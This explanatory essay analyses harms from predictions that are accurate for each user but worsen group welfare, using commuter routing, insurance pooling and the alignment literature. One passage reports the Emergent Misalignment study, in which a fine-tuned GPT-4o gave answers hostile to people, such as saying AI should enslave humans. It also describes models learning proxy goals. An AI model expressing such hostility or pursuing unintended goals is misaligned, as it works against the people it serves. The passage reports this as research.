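# Harms from predictions that are accurate for each user but adverse in aggregate

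## Predictors, recommenders and the difference between one user and many

People act on software predictions many times a day. A navigation app estimates the travel time for each route, a job site ranks vacancies, and a social network chooses which posts to show first. Firms mostly check these systems one case at a time, by asking whether a trip took as long as predicted or whether a user clicked on a post. A system can pass that check for every user and still leave users as a group worse off, because they share roads and compete for jobs, and one person's choice affects what is left for others. Economists, transport researchers and computer scientists have all studied such harms.

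### How engineers train a predictor

A predictor is a program that uses the known facts about a case to estimate an unknown fact about it. Engineers build it from past cases with known answers rather than writing its rule by hand. A procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its estimates come close to those answers.

Google Maps is a well-documented case. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the travel-time model that Google had put into service. The training data were past trips over stretches of road, each made of about twenty segments of 50 to 100 metres. For each trip, the data included the traffic speeds in the minutes before it and the usual speeds for that hour and weekday over the previous 17 weeks. The model was trained to predict how many seconds the trip took.

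A loss is a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction error. The Google team chose the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few unusual trips cannot dominate. The training objective is the sum of the penalties over all the examples, with whatever weights the engineers choose. Training repeatedly adjusts the predictor's internal numbers to lower this sum. The team then tested the predictor on trips it had kept out of training. In New York, the typical error on one stretch was about 37 seconds, compared with 42 for a simple sum based on current speeds. Over whole trips, in live use, it was about 119 seconds, compared with 130.

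Every term in that objective compares a predicted duration with an observed one, and none measures the total time that a city's drivers spend on the road. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues expect accurate predictions to help drivers avoid congested areas. They may well be right, but the training does not test this.

Traffic and tastes change, so engineers repeat the training on new data, which is called retraining. Some firms do it daily. This is complicated by the fact that the new data record what people did after seeing the earlier predictions.

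### From scores to a ranked list

A recommender is a predictor followed by a sorting step. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual method. A scoring function s(u, i, c) estimates how useful or engaging item i will be to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the device. The platform scores a large pool of candidate items and ranks them, showing the highest scores first.

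*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker of this kind, which LinkedIn runs for 1.2 billion members. Each training example pairs a post shown to a member with a record of whether the member paused over it for a long time, liked it, commented on it or shared it. The model uses up to a thousand of the member's recent posts and actions to compute a probability for each possible action on a new post. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most. If a member likes a post, a forecast of 90 percent gives a loss of 0.11, and a forecast of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day with the latest interactions.

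The model outputs a set of probabilities. To rank posts, the engineers multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. X (2026), formerly Twitter, publishes a formula of this kind for its main feed, with fifteen actions in the sum. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the same kind of sum in the formula the company released earlier, the first such release by a major platform.

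The ranking depends on the weights as well as the predictions. Suppose post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, and post B has 4 percent and 3 percent. If a comment counts the same as a like, A scores 0.11 and B 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts five times as much, A scores 0.15 and B 0.19, so B ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University's *Recommender Systems II* (2022) apply the same reasoning to money. An owner who earns three times as much from one item as from another will want to put it first as long as its chance of success is more than a third of the other's.

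### What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Accuracy is the closeness of predictions to what then happened, on cases outside the training data. Firms usually report it as an average, which can hide large errors for some users. At LinkedIn, extra information from members' profiles helped most with members who had fewer than ten past actions on record, about whom the model had the least information. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, treat correct predictions as a scarce good, so that whoever chooses between models also chooses which users get the correct predictions. "Accurate for each user" is therefore a stricter condition, which requires the error to be low for every user or small group and not only on average.

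Even if that condition holds, the system may still be predicting the wrong thing, since people don't always choose what serves them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping the bowl would disappear. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a forward-looking self, which decides only when the impulsive one loses interest. A longer session can therefore mean that the user is happier or that the user cannot stop. The platform's only goal in the model is its users'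 happiness, but it can still make them worse off because it infers happiness from time spent.

That work is theoretical, and so is most of the analysis in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024), which finds that ranking by engagement can deprive users of much of the value available to them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) provides some empirical evidence. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, and these resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did. The study covers only one group of users and one kind of content. LinkedIn considers its new ranker a success because time spent rose by 2.10 percent and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52 percent, but those figures cannot show whether members were glad of the change.

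The discussion so far concerns one person at a time. Someone who regrets an evening of videos would regret it just as much if nobody else used the platform. But accurate predictions for each user can also leave out how users affect each other, and knowing each user better does not solve this problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates people who receive suggestions about where to go. A recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences improved outcomes for 53.4 percent of them but left 27.8 percent worse off than with no recommender, partly because it ignored congestion. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles on recommenders, including navigation apps, and found it necessary to separate effects on individuals from "systemic" effects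 on the collective. Studies of individual and systemic effects often use the same words for different things.

### Three ideas from economics

An externality is an effect of one person's choice that falls on others. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind but experiences only their own delay. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a college with limited places, where admitting one student reduces the other applicants' chances.

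Social welfare is a stated measure of how well the whole group does. It is usually the sum of individual outcomes, sometimes weighted so that certain people's gains count for more. Someone has to choose the weights, even if they are equal. For commuters, the natural measure is total travel time, where lower is better. It is the number of drivers on each road times the minutes each one spends there, summed over all roads.

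An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. On a road network, this means no driver could save time by switching route while everyone else stays put. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody in it. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the standard reason this happens in traffic: drivers minimise their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause to others.

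### A hundred drivers and two roads

A hundred commuters travel each morning from the same suburb to the same town. The main road always takes 61 minutes, however many use it. A short, narrow lane takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so the trip takes 6 minutes with ten drivers and 60 with a hundred. By habit, half the commuters use each route, and each commuter alternates daily. With fifty drivers, the lane takes 30 minutes, so everyone spends 61 minutes one day and 30 the next, an average of 45.5.

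Nobody planned this arrangement, but it is almost the best possible. The group spends a total of 4,550 minutes a day, and the minimum, with 51 drivers in the lane, is 4,549.6.

Now an app forecasts both travel times and correctly shows each driver that the lane is faster. The first driver to follow it, who would have taken the main road that day out of habit, becomes the 51st in the lane. That driver's trip takes 30.6 minutes instead of 61, a saving of 30.4 minutes. The other fifty drivers in the lane lose 0.6 minutes each, or 30 minutes in total, so the group comes out 0.4 minutes ahead. Each driver who switches after that adds more time to the others' trips in total than the switch saves that driver.

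| Drivers in the lane | Lane time (min) | Average over all 100 drivers (min) | Saving for the next driver to switch (min) | Delay that driver causes to the others (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 45.5 | 30.4 | 30 |
| 60 | 36 | 46.0 | 24.4 | 36 |
| 75 | 45 | 49.0 | 15.4 | 45 |
| 90 | 54 | 54.7 | 6.4 | 54 |
| 99 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 60.0 | none left to switch | none |

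The saving shrinks as more drivers switch but stays positive, so drivers keep switching until all hundred are in the lane. Each of them now needs 60 minutes, 14.5 more than under the old habit. A single driver who returned to the main road would need 61 minutes, and one who went back to alternating would average 60.5. Nobody can gain by switching back, so this is an equilibrium, and the group now spends 6,000 minutes a day driving.

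The forecast "the lane is faster" was true on the first morning and remained true after everyone had acted on it. With n drivers in the lane, the trip takes 0.6 × n minutes. Since n cannot exceed 100, the trip never takes more than 60 minutes, which is less than the alternative's 61.

If the app showed "30 minutes" to all hundred drivers on the same morning and they all took the lane, the forecast would be wrong by half an hour. But if the lane gains one driver a day and the app bases each forecast on the day before, the forecast is off by only 36 seconds, well within the two-minute error that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues reported for real trips in New York. Once everyone is in the lane, a retrained app forecasts 60 minutes and the trip takes 60 minutes, so its loss is zero. Correct forecasts under the old habit, 30 minutes for the lane and 61 for the main road, would also have had zero loss.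 The training loss is therefore the same whether the group spends a total of 4,550 minutes on the road that morning or 6,000.

The figure of 61 avoids a tie. If the main road took exactly 60 minutes, the last driver would not care which road to use, and there would be more than one equilibrium. Feige (2024) illustrates this complication with two drivers in *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*. Feige opens these lecture notes with the navigation app Waze and asks whether its predictions of travel time lead to a good outcome on average.

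The example descends from one about carts that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, gives the modern version, in which selfish choice raises the average travel time from 3/4 to 1. That increase, by a factor of 4/3, is the largest possible in any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. The factor for the hundred commuters is close to that, at 1.32. Where travel times curve upward as traffic grows, the factor can be larger, up to about 2.15 for a type of curve popular in transport research. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou meant the two roads to illustrate a claim about competitive industries with rising costs, and he dropped them from later editions after the economist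 Frank Knight showed that the claim did not follow. Transport economists took the model up again in the 1950s.

Pigou's and Roughgarden's versions have no app. Drivers who know both roads crowd into the faster one without it. The commuters did better before the app only because habit had kept them from comparing routes, and real commuters may not have that habit. Measurements are needed to determine how much navigation services have changed real traffic. The arithmetic shows only that correct advice can be worth following for each person who gets it and still make everyone's morning commute 15 minutes longer.

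## What counts as an aggregate harm

Each of the hundred commuters lost almost 15 minutes a day because of the app, although its forecasts were accurate to within a minute. Many other complaints about predictive software resemble theirs but have different causes and need different remedies, so a useful definition of aggregate harm has to exclude some of them.

### Four conditions

Let a_i be the action that person i chooses, such as a route, and a_-i the actions of everyone else. The utility u_i(a_i, a_-i) is a number for how well person i fares, and it can depend on both. Social welfare W is the sum of these numbers. It changes with the adoption rate p, the share of people who receive and follow the predictions, so W(p) stands for welfare at that rate. A system causes an aggregate harm if four conditions hold:

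1. The predictions are accurate for each user, not only on average.
2. Each user gains individually. While a_-i stays fixed, u_i is higher if person i follows the prediction than if person i ignores it.
3. W(p) is lower than welfare under a named baseline, such as W(0), where nobody uses the system.
4. The loss reaches people through one another's choices. If each u_i depended on a_i alone, the loss would disappear.

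When the baseline is W(0), the loss can only come from interaction between people. Without it, every follower would gain, nobody else's outcome would change, and the sum could not fall. The fourth condition is necessary for other baselines, since users may be worse off with one app than with a rival simply because the rival gives better advice.

In the two-road example, utility is minus the minutes spent travelling. Before the app, each driver alternates between the lane and the 61-minute main road. If a share p of drivers now takes the lane every day while the rest keep alternating, the lane carries 50 + 50p drivers and takes 30 + 30p minutes. Adding up everyone's minutes gives

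W(p) = −(4,550 − 50p + 1,500p²).

The squared term soon dominates, and welfare drops below W(0) once more than one driver in thirty follows the app.

| Adoption rate | Daily average for followers (min) | Daily average for the rest (min) | Total for all 100 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 45.5 | 4,550 |
| 20% | 36 | 48.5 | 4,600 |
| 50% | 45 | 53 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 54 | 57.5 | 5,470 |
| 100% | 60 | none | 6,000 |

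Whenever some drivers follow the app and others don't, the followers have shorter trips, so each driver has a reason to follow it. A driver who was the app's only follower would save 15.2 minutes a day on average. If all 100 drivers saved that much, they would save 1,520 minutes a day in total, but when they all follow the app, they lose 1,450. The difference, 2,970 minutes a day, is the delay that followers cause one another.

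### Three meanings of accuracy

The first condition is ambiguous, because a prediction can be right in several ways.

A prediction can be right if others do not react to it. The first morning's prediction of "30 minutes" was right only in this sense, since it would have been wrong if all hundred drivers had acted on it at once. A forecaster could remove that error by allowing for the reaction.

A prediction can also be accurate after others have reacted, as the 60-minute forecast is once everyone is in the lane. In this case, there is no error for a more accurate forecaster to correct.

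Finally, a prediction can be right about what the user would endorse on reflection. A correct prediction of what someone will watch can fail this test, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a bowl of potato chips. If u_i measures what the person would endorse, a user who regrets a video did not gain by following the recommendation, and the case fails the second condition. Aggregate harms are hardest to deal with when the forecast stays right after everyone has reacted and each user, on reflection, would follow it again.

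Forecasting researchers have begun to study harm separately from error. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 forecasting experts from universities and other organisations. It classifies the harms they described by whether the forecast was accurate and whether anyone intended the harm. Most of their examples involve inaccurate forecasts, such as forecasts that led to aid being sent to the wrong places. But the taxonomy has a separate category for unintended harm from accurate forecasts, with two main examples.

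A correct forecast of an unavoidable illness can spoil a patient's remaining years, but this is not an aggregate harm, because the patient would suffer just as much if nobody else received a forecast. A correct forecast of a recession could meet all four conditions. It leads households and firms to cut their spending, which deepens the downturn. Saving is sensible for each household that expects a recession, but its spending cuts reduce other people's income. The kind of accuracy depends on whether the forecaster accounts for this reaction. Suppose the economy would have shrunk by 1 percent, but people's reaction makes it shrink by 2. A forecast of 1 percent was right only on the assumption that nobody would react, while a forecast of 2 percent turns out to be right. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues offer the recession as an illustration and do not measure a real one.

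### Losses that resemble aggregate harm

A large total can consist of many small, separate losses. If a million people each lose ten minutes to a video they regret, together they lose 19 years, but none of them loses anything because of the others. Each would have done better to ignore the recommendation, and the platform could fix the problem one user at a time. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues point out that nobody has much reason to speak up when a harm is spread thinly over society. That also applies to the drivers in the table who lose 3 minutes a day at 20 percent adoption, so we can't tell from a lack of complaints which kind of loss has occurred.

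Poor predictions for a minority can also be mistaken for an aggregate harm. A travel-time app with an average error of two minutes may be off by one minute for 90 percent of drivers and by eleven for the rest. Chang and Ugander (2021), in *To Recommend or Not?*, separate each user's loss from the average loss. In their model, a recommender estimates a user's tastes from one noisy observation and picks the closest item. Shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls every estimate toward the average user, reduces the average error but also shifts the picks toward the middle, even for people whose tastes are far from it. If those people get poor matches, the first condition fails, and they would get poor matches even if they were the platform's only users.

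The third kind of case is a transfer, in which some people gain what others lose. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) imagines identical people who each own 100 units of corn now, plus tradable claims to 200 units next year in one state of the world or 80 in the other. If one person learns privately that the first state will occur, that person can sell the claims to the 80 units, knowing they will be worthless, for 40 units of present corn and use the proceeds to buy claims to 133 more units of next year's corn. The harvest is no bigger, so the gain comes entirely at other people's expense. If everyone had learned the same thing at once, prices would have adjusted and nobody would have gained.

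If W is just the amount of corn, this transfer fails the third condition. It becomes a real loss when people spend resources to get the forecast. Hirshleifer compares this to a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 to society. Several owners may still pay for the race together because each expects to win money from the others.

### Perfect forecasts and the insurance pool

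Another argument in Hirshleifer's paper is a harder test of the definition. Take a hundred people who own 20,000 each. Ten of them will lose 10,000 this year, but nobody knows which ten, so each faces a 10 percent risk. If everyone pays 1,000 into a pool, it collects 100,000 and covers all ten losses, and everyone ends the year with 19,000. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this "chance solidarity". People don't need to be generous to take part if they dislike risk enough and an insurer organises the sharing.

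Now a perfect forecaster tells each person whether they will have a loss. If only one person gets a forecast, it is worth 900 to them on average, because they have a 90 percent chance of learning that they don't need to make the 1,000 contribution. When one safe person leaves, the other 99 must pay 1,010 each. When half the safe people have left, the remaining 55 must pay 1,818 each. Once all ninety have left, the last ten would each have to pay 10,000 to insure a loss of 10,000, so the pool collapses.

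Measured in money, the forecasts only cause a transfer. Ninety people are 1,000 richer than they would have been with the pool, ten people are 9,000 poorer, and the total is 1.9 million either way. But before the forecasts arrive, nobody knows which group they will be in, and anyone who dislikes risk would rather have the pool. The pool guarantees each person 19,000, while the forecasts give each person a 90 percent chance of 20,000 and a 10 percent chance of 10,000, which also averages 19,000. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as in Hirshleifer's numerical example, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 18,661, so each person would pay up to 339 to prevent the forecasts.

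Hirshleifer reached the same conclusion using claims to corn rather than insurance pools. A community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. The forecasts do no damage if the hundred people sign a binding contract for the year before the forecasts arrive. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, make a similar point about medical tests. They call the danger of being placed in a more expensive group "classification risk", and they trace the inefficiency to the lack of insurance against the test result itself.

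The case therefore meets all four conditions, provided that W accounts for people's dislike of risk and the baseline is a world with the pool. No forecast is wrong, each person gains by acting on their own forecast, and the harm comes from how their departure changes the price for everyone else.

Two changes to the assumptions weaken the result considerably. The first is to let people act on the warning in other ways. If someone who knew about a coming loss could prevent it for 2,000, the forecasts would leave ninety people with 20,000 and ten with 18,000. Everyone would prefer that prospect to the pool. When Hirshleifer adds production to his model, a public forecast similarly helps people invest in the right things. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, precise, free public information helps people prepare for shocks but makes the shocks harder to insure against. Society is better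 off without that information when insurance offers the better protection.

The other change is to make the forecasts imperfect, so that they only divide the hundred people into fifty with a 4 percent risk and fifty with a 16 percent risk. If each group forms its own pool, the contributions are 400 and 1,600. Judged before the forecasts are made, each person is worse off by about 10, compared with 339 under perfect forecasts. Most of the harm occurs only when forecasts are far more precise than this.

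Insurers and regulators in Britain are now debating how far that will go. Garlick's *Can AI really weaken traditional risk pooling?* reports on a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. People consulted for the review worried that finer data and AI pricing would weaken the sharing of costs between customers. Adam Pichon of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which supplies analytics to insurers, replied that a large share of claims will always be random, so some sharing will survive. The arithmetic above supports him up to a point, but his firm has an interest in the answer. Neither side has measured a loss.

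A single insurer cannot easily protect the pool by ignoring the forecasts. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, insurers whose prices depart from the true risk attract the customers they undercharge and lose the ones they overcharge. A ban on risk-based prices would bind all insurers, but Dionne and Rothschild show that its effect depends on whether people must buy cover. If everyone has to buy the same full insurance, the ban only moves money between people who already know their risk. If they can opt out, low-risk customers may leave, which raises premiums, and the pool can still collapse.

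### Which baseline?

The first objection to the definition is that whether the app did harm depends on what it is compared with, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the harm. The commuters' total of 6,000 minutes a day is far more than under their old habit, but no more than if they had all compared the two roads without an app. If they had all taken the main road before the app arrived, the total would have been 6,100 minutes, and the app would have saved them 100 minutes a day.

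This difficulty is common because researchers usually see only what happens with the system in place. Chang and Ugander address it by modelling the alternative, in which users search for films on their own and judge them from trailers and reviews. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest comparing the consequences of publishing a forecast with those of keeping it private.

In *POTs*, the software researchers Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) use a more demanding baseline. They start from requirements engineering, which distinguishes the requirements, which describe the desired situation in the world, from the specification, which describes what the program must do to bring it about. Engineers normally check that the program meets the specification and that the specification serves the requirements. Kulynych and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a system can pass both checks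 and still impose externalities that neither document mentions. For example, the commuters' app might have a specification to forecast each trip to within two minutes and a requirement to show each driver the faster road. It meets both and still lengthens the average trip.

They define an externality as the difference in B, the true benefit to society, between two versions of the system. One is the version the provider chooses using its own, possibly mistaken, estimate of B. The other is the version it would have chosen with full knowledge, which they call a "god's view". For one class of benefit functions, they show that small errors in the estimate cause a loss that grows roughly with the square of the error.

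A baseline of perfect knowledge is useful for finding room for improvement, but it is too strict for deciding whether a system has done damage, since even the commuters' old habit fell slightly short of the best possible total. It is more practical to take the baseline from the decision at hand. A city deciding whether to allow an app should compare W(p) with W(0). A company planning to expand from 20 to 80 percent of drivers should compare the outcomes at those two rates, and an engineer choosing between two designs should compare the outcomes under each.

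### Whose welfare, and how to add it up

At 20 percent adoption, the app's users save a total of 190 minutes a day, while other drivers lose 240. The app is a success if W includes only its users, but harmful if W includes everyone equally. It may still be a success if the users' time deserves extra weight, as it might for ambulance crews. The definition doesn't specify these weights, so anyone who uses it has to say who counts and by how much. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit draw a related distinction between direct alignment, with the operator's goals, and social alignment, with the goals of everyone affected.

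The claim that a system causes aggregate harm is much easier to defend when everyone is worse off, because the conclusion doesn't depend on how each person's losses are weighted. This happens once about 52 percent of drivers follow the app, because followers as well as non-followers then have longer trips than under the old habit.

Whether a case counts as an aggregate harm can also depend on whether W includes people outside the system. As the navigation app Waze grew popular, it filled Leonia, a New Jersey town next to a bridge into New York City, with rush-hour traffic. The town briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but the closure was illegal. The drivers may well have saved time, so this is an aggregate harm only if W includes the residents and their losses exceed the drivers' gains. Kulynych and colleagues do not measure either. They use Leonia to demonstrate a "protective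 optimization technology", a tool that lets affected people push back without the provider's cooperation. On a map of the town with 661 road segments, they calculated which streets to slow down, for example with speed bumps or stop signs, so that the detour would no longer be faster. They estimate that Waze diverts drivers once highway traffic falls below about 31 miles per hour, and that slowing selected streets by up to 75 percent would lower that threshold to 19. These figures depend on an assumption about how Waze chooses routes, and the researchers did not test the changes on real streets.

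The same question could arise in banking. *The Mills Review* (2026), the British review that discussed insurance pools, also reports a concern about AI agents that instantly move each customer's savings to a better account. Savers would earn more, but banks would have less dependable funding and might charge borrowers more to compensate. This may not happen, and if it does, whether it lowers welfare depends on how one weighs savers' gains against borrowers' losses.

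### When a benefit disappears

The last objection is that when the insurance pool collapses, the ten unlucky members lose a benefit but do not suffer a harm. Nobody takes anything from them. The other ninety only stop helping to pay for losses they now know will fall on others. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues provisionally define harm as setting back someone's interests "unjustly or wrongly", and by that standard the people who leave may have harmed no one.

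Philosophers also use a comparative account of harm, in which harm means only that a person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. The four conditions follow this account. The 9,000 that each of the ten loses is therefore a harm, but this doesn't imply that the people who left the pool, or the driver who took the faster road, did anything wrong. A reader who wants to keep "harm" for wrongdoing can replace it with "loss" without any other change.

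A benefit can shrink without becoming a loss. In a Danish trial of online job advice, advised jobseekers gained less as more of their competitors received advice. If such gains fall to zero but no lower, nobody is worse off than without the advice, so there is no aggregate harm relative to W(0). There may still be aggregate harm relative to a smaller programme, and an employment agency needs that comparison to decide how many people to advise.

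## How aggregate harm differs from inner misalignment, outer misalignment and specification error

When software leaves people worse off, engineers usually look for a fault, such as wrong data, a badly chosen training objective, or a goal that the model learned in training but nobody gave it. The commuters' app seems to have none of these faults, yet it makes its hundred users lose a total of 1,450 minutes a day. This suggests that aggregate harm is a separate kind of problem, but whether it is depends on whose goals the app is supposed to serve.

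### Faults in the data, the objective and the model

A specification error is an ordinary mistake in setting up a task, such as a wrong label, a missing constraint or unrepresentative data. A well-known example is a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A recommender has a similar fault if it counts a video as watched when autoplay ran it after the user fell asleep.

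Outer misalignment is a gap between the training objective and what the designers or users want. A video service has this problem if it wants satisfied subscribers but trains its ranker on minutes watched. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines outer alignment as closing the gap between the objective and "the intended goal of the programmers".

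By that definition, the hospital score was also outer misaligned, because its makers wanted it to predict illness but trained it to predict cost. The two categories overlap, but the practical difference is that a better label can fix the hospital score, while nobody has a label for what a user would endorse on reflection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "specification problem" for any gap between the performance measure and what the designers intended, so the term covers both categories.

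Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues a goal that differs from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, a program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second program heads for the red objects. A recommender could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains an assistant to plan evenings out that users will rate highly, and the best restaurants in the training data are always the busiest. The assistant may learn to look for crowds and keep doing so in a city where the crowded restaurants are bad.

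Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "inner misalignment" only to models that search for the option that scores best on an objective represented inside them. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A model that predicts travel time from traffic speeds probably doesn't search either, so inner misalignment is unlikely to explain harm from a simple predictor.

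Language models are more plausible candidates. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When the model was then asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were hostile to people, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The extra training had not rewarded such answers. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search inside the model, and the main result shows only how the model answered.

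### The argument for a separate category

The case for treating aggregate harm separately has four premises:

1. The system's target is what each user wants.
2. The system learned that target and pursues no other goal.
3. The data and labels are sound.
4. The group still loses.

If the first premise holds, outer misalignment does not explain the loss. The second premise rules out inner misalignment, and the third rules out specification error. The loss must therefore come from the effect of people's choices on one another.

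The commuters' app appears to satisfy all four conditions. Each driver wants to know which road is faster, and the app forecasts exactly that. Once everyone is in the lane, its error is zero. Its records of past trips are correct. Unlimited data and a perfect training procedure would not reduce the time the group loses.

The first premise is the weak point, because "what each user wants" can mean two things. A driver choosing a road this morning wants the faster one. Asked which app all hundred commuters should have, the same driver wants one that keeps about half of them on the main road. Both preferences are coherent and sincere, but the app was trained to satisfy the first and prevents the second from being met.

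A critic can therefore say that the app is just a case of outer misalignment. Its objective is the accuracy of each forecast, but people want it to give everyone a short commute. The objective was therefore wrong from the start, measured against social welfare W. The critic doesn't need to appeal to outsiders such as the residents of Leonia, since the app's own users would vote to change the objective.

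If the programmers intended to build an accurate forecaster, they succeeded, and the app is outer aligned under Hubinger and colleagues' original definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, however, Hubinger described outer alignment as aligning "the human goals" with the loss function. He explained these goals as what "you're trying to get it to do", which doesn't specify who "you" refers to when a hundred people use one system.

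### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) addresses this ambiguity by distinguishing direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment is alignment with the goals of the operator, the person or company that creates and controls the system, while social alignment is alignment with the goals of society. The two differ because of externalities.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed because he set too narrow a goal and overlooked a side effect he cares about, they class this as a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system has done what he wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment. The software, the data and the polarisation are the same in both cases, and the classification depends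 only on what Mark wants.

Because the operator in this scheme is not the user, a feed can serve its operator well and its users badly. A full account therefore needs at least three standards. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses separate measures for the recommender, its users and society. In its simulation, people in a network play a game in which each can cooperate or cheat, and those with a cheating neighbour may ask a recommender for a new contact. The recommender's measure is the number of contacts replaced, a user's is the payoff from the game, and society's is the share of people who cooperate. Recommending only cheaters produced the most replacements, because satisfied users stop asking. Recommenders trained to maximise replacements usually left the network worse off than those trained to maximise cooperation.

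Those users got bad contacts, so the harm was partly individual. Another rule in the simulation, which introduced cooperators to cooperators and cheats to cheats, comes closer to an aggregate harm. It gave each cooperator the best possible contact, yet cooperation spread less well than when the recommender picked contacts at random. Carvalho suspects that the sorting kept cheats away from cooperators they might have imitated, but he did not test this.

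Korinek and Balwit concede part of the critic's point. If society had a complete set of preferences and operated the system itself, they write, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment. The commuters' app would then be an ordinary case of a badly chosen objective. But they say no real society meets this ideal. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences, short of letting one person decide, avoids such problems in general. Society is left with a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which people broadly agree. They define a system as socially misaligned when it goes against that ranking.

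On this view, whether the commuters' app counts as misaligned depends on how many drivers follow it. Above about 52 percent, even its followers are worse off, so everyone can agree that the old habit was better. At 20 percent, the followers gain at the other drivers' expense, so the drivers may disagree about which arrangement they prefer. Korinek and Balwit also don't count every externality as misalignment. A company that wins customers with a better AI system hurts its rivals, and most societies accept that.

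In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) treat misalignment as a property of a population rather than of a single system. Their score is the probability that two members picked at random have conflicting goals on a given issue. Two members can therefore be aligned on one issue and misaligned on another, and the score depends on who belongs to the population.

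The commuter example shows a limit of this approach. The score measures disagreement, but an aggregate harm can be at its worst when everyone it affects agrees about it. Suppose the population is the hundred drivers and the app, and the issue is whether the app should show everyone the faster road. At 20 percent adoption, the 20 followers and the app are on one side and 80 drivers are on the other, so the score is 2 × 21 × 80 / (101 × 100), or 0.33. At full adoption, all hundred drivers would prefer the old habit and only the app is on the other side, so the score falls to 0.02, even though the group's loss has grown from 50 minutes a day to 1,450.

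### What depends on the label

The app is aligned if judged by how it answers each driver's question about this morning's roads, but misaligned if judged by the group's total travel time. Both descriptions are true, and neither changes the length of anyone's commute, so any remaining disagreement may seem to be only about words.

The right fix does depend on the kind of problem, however. Suppose the video service finds a good measure of satisfaction and trains its ranker on that instead of minutes watched. The better objective is enough to fix the problem, because each user gets better recommendations and has every reason to follow them.

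If the app's engineers made it minimize total travel time instead of maximizing forecast accuracy, it would send 51 drivers down the lane and 49 along the main road. Each of those 49 would spend 61 minutes on a trip that would take 31.2 minutes in the lane, so each could save almost half an hour by ignoring the advice. A rival app that showed the faster road would win them over. The new objective is right, but it works only if something else keeps drivers to the plan, such as a toll, a rule or an agreement to take turns.

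Korinek and Balwit make the same practical distinction. They expect solutions to direct alignment to come mainly from better implementation, while social alignment also needs norms, laws and taxes. A critic could accept this and still prefer the term "outer misalignment with respect to society", since the harm may fit a broad enough definition of outer misalignment. There is good reason to use a separate name, though, because that term suggests that a better loss function would be enough, which isn't true in the commuters' case.

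### The dispute over recommenders

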